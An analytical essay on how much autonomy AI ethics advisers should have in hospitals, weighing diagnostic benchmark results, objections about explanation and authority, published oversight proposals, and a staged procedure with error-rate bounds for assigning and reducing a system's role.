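*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a newer scale for AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. Its five levels depend on the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. The scale is too coarse for comparing advisers, because the first four roles in the table would probably all count as its lowest level. But Feng and colleagues usefully treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since developers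 can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools a system can use. An adviser with no access to the ordering software can't order or block a transfusion, however little supervision it gets.

A system's official role may differ from its role in practice. If reviewers approve every recommendation within seconds, a system that is only meant to recommend is in effect acting unless someone stops it.

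### The case for giving the system more to do

Ethicists are scarce, especially in rural and underfunded hospitals. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, oppose AI ethics consultation but accept that software would be cheaper than specialists and wouldn't get tired or need time off. Meier and colleagues suggest that METHAD could help train students, or give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee. An imperfect adviser may be better than none. The shortage is therefore a reason to let the system advise more people, but it doesn't justify letting the system act without approval.

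Emergencies provide a better argument for letting the system act on its own. Meier and colleagues foresee situations that require more morally relevant decisions than people could make. Without AI, staff would then have to rush decisions or treat whoever arrived first. But Meier and colleagues don't intend METHAD for unsupervised use in the foreseeable future, and they consider it essential that people can override or appeal its decisions. A hospital can also agree on the rules before an emergency, while there is time to debate them, and leave only their application to the system.

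The newest argument comes from a study of diagnosis that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. It tested MAI-DxO, a system that asks for information, requests tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. The company's announcement was titled *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

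These figures suggest that a human reviewer could do harm. Suppose a system with 83% accuracy and a physician with 36% accuracy diagnose the same 100 patients. They must both be right about at least 19 of them, since 83 and 36 add up to 119, so the physician can correct the system's diagnosis for at most 17 patients. The system is right and the physician wrong for at least 47, the difference between 83 and 36. If the physician overruled the system at every disagreement, the number of correct diagnoses would fall from 83 to 36.

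The study didn't test physicians as reviewers, though. It compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, left out specialist teams and used simulated cases. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but that will also compare the system with physicians' independent assessments. An earlier trial is more relevant, because it found that GPT-4 alone did better than physicians who could consult it. The case for giving AI more say in diagnosis is strong.

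### Does skill at diagnosis give AI moral authority?

Diagnostic skill matters in ethical dilemmas because they contain factual questions, such as how likely the man with the bleeding ulcer is to die without a transfusion. If an AI estimates this more accurately than his doctors, they should use its estimate, and a reviewer should be slow to overrule that estimate.

An AI's greater skill at predicting the risk doesn't give it the right to decide what to do about it. Doctors already know far more about diagnosis than most of their patients, yet they have no right to override a competent refusal. The man has the final say because the body and the life are his, so his authority doesn't depend on whether he predicts outcomes better than a doctor or a machine.

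A supporter of more system autonomy could reply that the patient's wishes don't settle many dilemmas, and that in those cases the alternative to the AI's judgement is that of clinicians and ethicists. That is fair, but the relevant evidence would then be skill at ethics. Microsoft's study scored answers against a known diagnosis, whereas tests of ethical advice score them against the opinions of chosen judges. An AI that matched a good panel in nearly every case would be worth consulting as an adviser, but its authority would still come from the people whose judgement it matched.

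### Can anyone explain the recommendation?

Byrnes and Robinson first object that AI can't explain its ethical recommendations in the way clinicians need. Their example is based on a case one of them handled as a hospital ethicist. A 17-year-old, HIV-positive since birth, was in hospital for something minor and began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. He clearly understood his situation. The nurses were troubled by both options, letting him stop and forcing the drugs on him.

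The ethicist agreed that forcing a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient is sometimes right. But this patient would need the drugs twice a day indefinitely, and staff would have to force each dose on him. In the long run, the treatment couldn't work without his cooperation. Once the nurses understood this, they could explain the decision to his family and to colleagues.

Suppose an AI had also advised respecting his refusal, and had shown that it gave patient autonomy more weight than the medical benefit. Byrnes and Robinson compare this kind of explanation to saying that one football team beat another because it scored more points. The nurses would still not know why autonomy should have been given more weight.

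They don't think a language model could fill the gap by supplying reasons afterwards. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean section so he can leave to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons. The reasons may be good, but they aren't why he recommended the operation.

This objection is weaker when a person reviews the advice. The obstetrician's patient could still check whether the reasons he found apply to her, whatever his motive. The point about twice-daily doses is good whoever makes it, and nurses who understand it can defend the decision as their own. They would have to test the reasons first, because a language model can argue persuasively for either answer. When a system acts alone, nobody has tested its reasons, so the objection applies fully.

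Byrnes and Robinson also believe that not even the programmers could work out why such a system weighs considerations as it does. This claim is too strong for MedEthEx, since an ethicist can trace each clause of its rule to a particular patient and verdict. By their own account, ethicists partly explain their advice by comparing a case with clearer ones. MedEthEx allows such comparisons, but only for one type of dilemma.

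### Advice that clinicians may ignore, or must follow

Their second objection is a dilemma about authority. If clinicians are free to ignore the AI, they will follow it only when they already agree with it, so consulting it is a waste of time. If they have to follow it, nobody can stop its bad recommendations, and a mistake caused by a typing error or a gap in the training data could become standard practice. Staff ethicists could check the advice, but paying them would defeat the purpose of buying the software.

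Clinicians can ignore human ethicists too, but Byrnes and Robinson argue that an ethicist's advice is harder to dismiss because the ethicist gives reasons and answers objections. The ethicist also learns about the patient through conversation, while a program has only the information the clinician enters.

The first half of the dilemma is doubtful because the trolley experiments showed that optional advice does change minds. This makes the second half more worrying, since officially optional advice may carry much of the force of an order.

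Language models have also made software more like a human ethicist. They can ask for missing facts and respond to objections, although they still depend on what the clinician tells them. Having one ethicist review AI-prepared cases for several hospitals might cost less than having an ethicist in each, but it would be worthwhile only if the reviews caught enough bad advice.

### Responsibility, a hearing and moral deference

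If a patient comes to harm because staff followed an AI, it may be unclear whether to blame the nurse or doctor, the programmers, or the administrators who approved the system. Byrnes and Robinson think the answer depends largely on who had the authority to prevent the harm. A hospital can reduce this uncertainty by naming in advance who is responsible for each recommendation and who is responsible for the system's role. This won't help if the named person has no time or power to intervene.

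Doctors and patients already accept some devices that act on their own. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock without anyone approving it at that moment, and the people who made, fitted and programmed the device remain answerable for their work. But its task is narrow, and the patient usually agreed to it beforehand. An AI that overrode a patient's refusal would have neither a narrow task nor the patient's prior agreement.

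Patients also have a claim to be heard. Meier and colleagues cite research in which people cared as much about a fair process as a fair result, whether or not they agreed with the result. People are less willing to accept a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor makes it. A hearing requires someone to listen to the patient and someone who can change the decision in response. A chatbot has more time to listen than a busy doctor does and might well collect more of what matters, but a system that acts alone leaves no person able to change the decision.

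Moral deference means adopting someone else's moral verdict without understanding the reasons for it. Most people would take a pharmacist's word about a dose, but many would find it odd to believe that a transfusion was morally wrong only because an expert said so. One explanation is that acting well involves understanding why the action is right. In practice, a clinician who defers also can't answer the family's questions and may not notice when the next patient differs in a way that matters.

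One reply is that the patient's interests matter more than the clinician's moral understanding. If the adviser is more reliable, a clinician who rejects its advice to think for herself is taking a risk with the patient's life. This is a good reply, but it depends on evidence that the adviser is more reliable in cases like this one, and such evidence is hard to obtain in ethics. It is also a stronger argument for taking the advice than for removing the clinician from the decision.

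### Three proposals for keeping control

Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, are concerned with agents that make clinical decisions under little or no supervision. They point to a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in early 2025 that would recognise AI systems as practitioners eligible to prescribe. They propose:

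- an "ethical reasoning module" that reviews the agent's decisions and keeps a record for auditors;
- conditions that trigger human intervention, such as a high-risk or irreversible treatment;
- a profile of each patient's values and wishes, which can change with the circumstances;
- tools and training to help ethics committees review agents' decisions;
- an open international collection of ethical test cases;
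- "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators supervise real-world use for a limited time.

The rule about irreversible treatment would limit system autonomy most, because so many serious dilemmas involve such treatment. But the rule relies on a person noticing mistakes, and Bisson and colleagues set no standard for measuring whether that person does. The reasoning module is a less convincing check because, if it is another language model, it may share the agent's priorities.

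Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, offer an algorithm from researchers at Oxford and Monash universities that matches oversight to risk. A hospital first checks that the system has a sound scientific basis and could work in practice. It then estimates the possible harms and benefits:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × uncertainty

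expected benefit = probability of benefit × size of benefit × uncertainty

Uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. Weaker evidence therefore increases the expected harm, which makes sense because poor evidence is a reason for caution, but it also increases the expected benefit. Suppose a benefit has a probability of 0.5 and a size of 4. The expected benefit is 2.5 with a confidence of 0.8 and 10 with a confidence of 0.2, so a developer with weaker evidence gets a better score. Multiplying probability and size by confidence instead of uncertainty would give 1.6 and 0.4, so weaker evidence would lower the score.

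The result places a system in one of three tiers. Minimal-risk systems need only monitoring and little human oversight. Moderate-risk and high-risk systems need approval from a research ethics committee, human oversight and clinical studies. Allen and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundaries between the tiers, which allows odd results. For example, they place embryo selection in the high-risk tier but liver transplant allocation in the moderate-risk tier, even though they mention its "life-or-death consequences".

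Consent-GPT is a proposed chatbot that would talk to patients before surgery and seek their consent. Clinicians would at first review every conversation, and later perhaps only those that the chatbot, a clinician or the patient had flagged as difficult. Patients could choose to talk to a human instead. That choice is a good safeguard for ethical advice too, but relying on flags is risky because language models give firm answers on cases that divide physicians, and so may not flag them. A hospital that reduced its checks in this way should keep reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases.

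Dutta Roy (2025), in *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, proposes a system that would use much more of the patient's story than METHAD does. The ethics team would interview relatives and staff. BAIA would look for a similar past case and draw a "mattering map" of what the patient and family care about most. It would then weigh the principles, run "what-if" scenarios and consult other systems, including METHAD.

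Dutta Roy works through two published cases, one about a 68-year-old man with multiple organ failure whose family wanted every possible treatment. The paper describes what BAIA would do at each step but gives no recommendation for either patient. Its conclusion that BAIA can reduce staff's moral distress is therefore a prediction. BAIA's interviews would restore some of the conversations that a yes-or-no adviser skips, though Dutta Roy accepts that the time required could rule BAIA out for urgent decisions.

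| Proposal | Main limit on the system | What it leaves open | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisson and colleagues | A person steps in for high-risk or irreversible decisions | Whether that person catches mistakes | None reported |
| Allen and colleagues | Oversight rises with risk | Where one risk tier ends and the next begins | Applied on paper to a hypothetical chatbot |
| Dutta Roy | Care professionals stay central to the decision | How to tell whether the advice is right | Applied on paper to two published cases |

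Apparently nobody has tested any of the three as a whole on live ethical cases.

### A procedure for choosing the role

A hospital could choose the system's role by asking six questions about each type of decision. Each unfavourable answer limits how much the system may do on its own, and the strictest limit applies. Adding up points would be a mistake, because a good score for speed could then offset the risk of forced treatment, much as a large medical benefit outweighed refusals in the early METHAD. This proposed procedure is untested.

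| Question | Unfavourable answer | Highest role allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff undo the result? | No | Recommend an option |
| How bad is the worst likely error? | Death, forced treatment or a lost chance of survival | Recommend an option |
| Is there time for a proper review? | No | Supply facts and questions, or apply a rule that people agreed on in advance |
| Do well-informed people agree on such cases? | No | Lay out both sides |
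| Do reviewers catch enough bad advice? | No, or nobody has measured it | Lay out both sides |
| Can the patient or family appeal to someone who can change the decision in time? | No | Lay out both sides |

If all six answers are favourable and the system's error rate is low enough, it may act unless stopped. It should act alone only on tasks where a mistake hardly matters or someone is certain to notice it.

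Before removing human reviewers, a hospital would have to show that the adviser rarely makes serious errors unaided, and that takes far more cases than most hospitals have. Supporters of more system autonomy would draw the opposite conclusion from the fifth question, arguing that reviewers should be removed if they can add more errors than they remove, but a poor review is no evidence that the adviser is good.

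### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose an adviser makes no serious errors in *n* independent test cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 - *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

highest plausible rate = 1 - 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors this could mean in 10,000 decisions |
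|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A committee that sees two cases a week would need nearly three years to collect 300 cases and about 29 years to collect 3,000. Developers would replace the model many times in that period, and the committee would have to restart its count each time. Hospitals would therefore have to pool their cases or write new ones.

The limits apply only to the mix of cases in the test. If 30 of the 300 cases were competent refusals, the adviser could still get nearly 10% of such refusals wrong. The limits also hold only if the auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true error rate could be as high as about 2% even with no errors found in 300 cases. A single error raises the number of cases needed to support a limit of 0.1% from about 3,000 to about 4,750.

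Counting errors also works only where the hospital can recognise them. When a dilemma has two defensible options, no number of cases will show that the system can safely choose between them alone.

### Three decisions

| | Drafting questions for a family meeting | Advising on a competent refusal | Ranking patients for intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff undo the result? | Yes | No | Often not |
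| Worst likely error | A missing or hurtful question | Forced treatment, or death after a refusal that was not valid | The death of someone who should have had a bed |
| Time for review | Usually enough | From minutes to weeks | Often very little |
| Human agreement | Matters little for a list of questions | High, once the facts are clear | Low |
| Measuring the reviewers | Simple, using lists with deliberate gaps | Possible, using seeded refusals | Hard, except for factual mistakes |
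| Route of appeal | The family can raise anything at the meeting | The patient can ask for another clinician | Of little use once another patient has the bed |

The system can draft questions for a family meeting and send them to staff without prior approval. Feng and colleagues note that even an agent with limited capabilities can work autonomously on a simple, well-defined task. The clinician running the meeting will read the questions anyway and can drop any that are hurtful. The main danger is that the list looks complete but omits an important question, such as whether the patient ever discussed dying with her daughter. Staff should write down a few of their own questions before they open the draft. If the hospital wants to send the list directly to relatives, someone should approve it first.

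A competent adult's valid refusal of treatment settles the matter, so the adviser has little to weigh, and the high level of agreement about such cases does not justify giving it more autonomy. The adviser should help establish whether the refusal is valid by searching for documents and asking about capacity, pressure from relatives and whether the patient understands the consequences. If there is time for a proper review and the hospital has measured its reviewers' performance, the adviser may also recommend respecting the refusal. It should never be able to authorise treatment against a valid refusal. When a patient is bleeding heavily, the adviser should supply only facts and questions, and the clinicians should decide.

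The 17-year-old who refused his HIV drugs would need a different approach, because well-informed people can disagree about when to override a minor of that age. The adviser should present both sides, including the burden of forcing two doses a day on him, and let the people who can talk to him weigh them.

The argument from emergencies is strongest for ranking patients for intensive care beds, but this is also where people disagree most about what is fair. Meier and colleagues note that countries' guidelines for allocating these beds differed widely during the Covid-19 pandemic. If a system chose its own weights, it would settle a political question without public disclosure. People should therefore agree on the rule in advance and publish it, and the system should only collect the facts and apply the rule. METHAD would be unsuitable because it leaves out justice.

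A triage team should confirm each bed allocation, and a second clinician should be available to correct factual mistakes before anyone is given the bed. If there are too many patients for the team to consider individually, the system could rank them under the published rule while the team checks the cases closest to the cut-off. That would probably be fairer than admitting whoever arrived first. The system should not be able to withdraw a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, because a person should take responsibility for that decision and explain it to the family.

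### Moving a system back to a lower role

A hospital should decide what will reduce a system's role before it grants that role. Byrnes and Robinson warn that institutional inertia makes practices hard to reconsider once they are established, and staff who have come to depend on an adviser will find reasons to keep it. The hospital should move the system to a lower role if any of these happens:

- it recommends breaking a hard constraint, even if a reviewer stops it;
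- its developer updates the model, or the hospital changes the prompt, until new tests are complete;
- reviewers' catch rate on seeded cases falls below the agreed minimum;
- its recommendations differ between groups of patients in a way that nobody can justify;
- patients or relatives win several appeals for the same reason;
- reviewers lose the time or authority they had when the hospital approved the role.

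One serious error may be enough to justify reducing a system's autonomy. If a hospital approved the system because it made no serious errors in 300 cases, one in the same number of cases would raise the highest plausible rate of serious errors from 1% to about 1.6%, above the limit the hospital had accepted.

Any senior clinician on duty should be able to reduce the system's role immediately, but raising it again should require new evidence and a decision by people who did not build or buy the system. The approval should expire after a fixed period, such as a year, so that someone has to make the case for renewing it.
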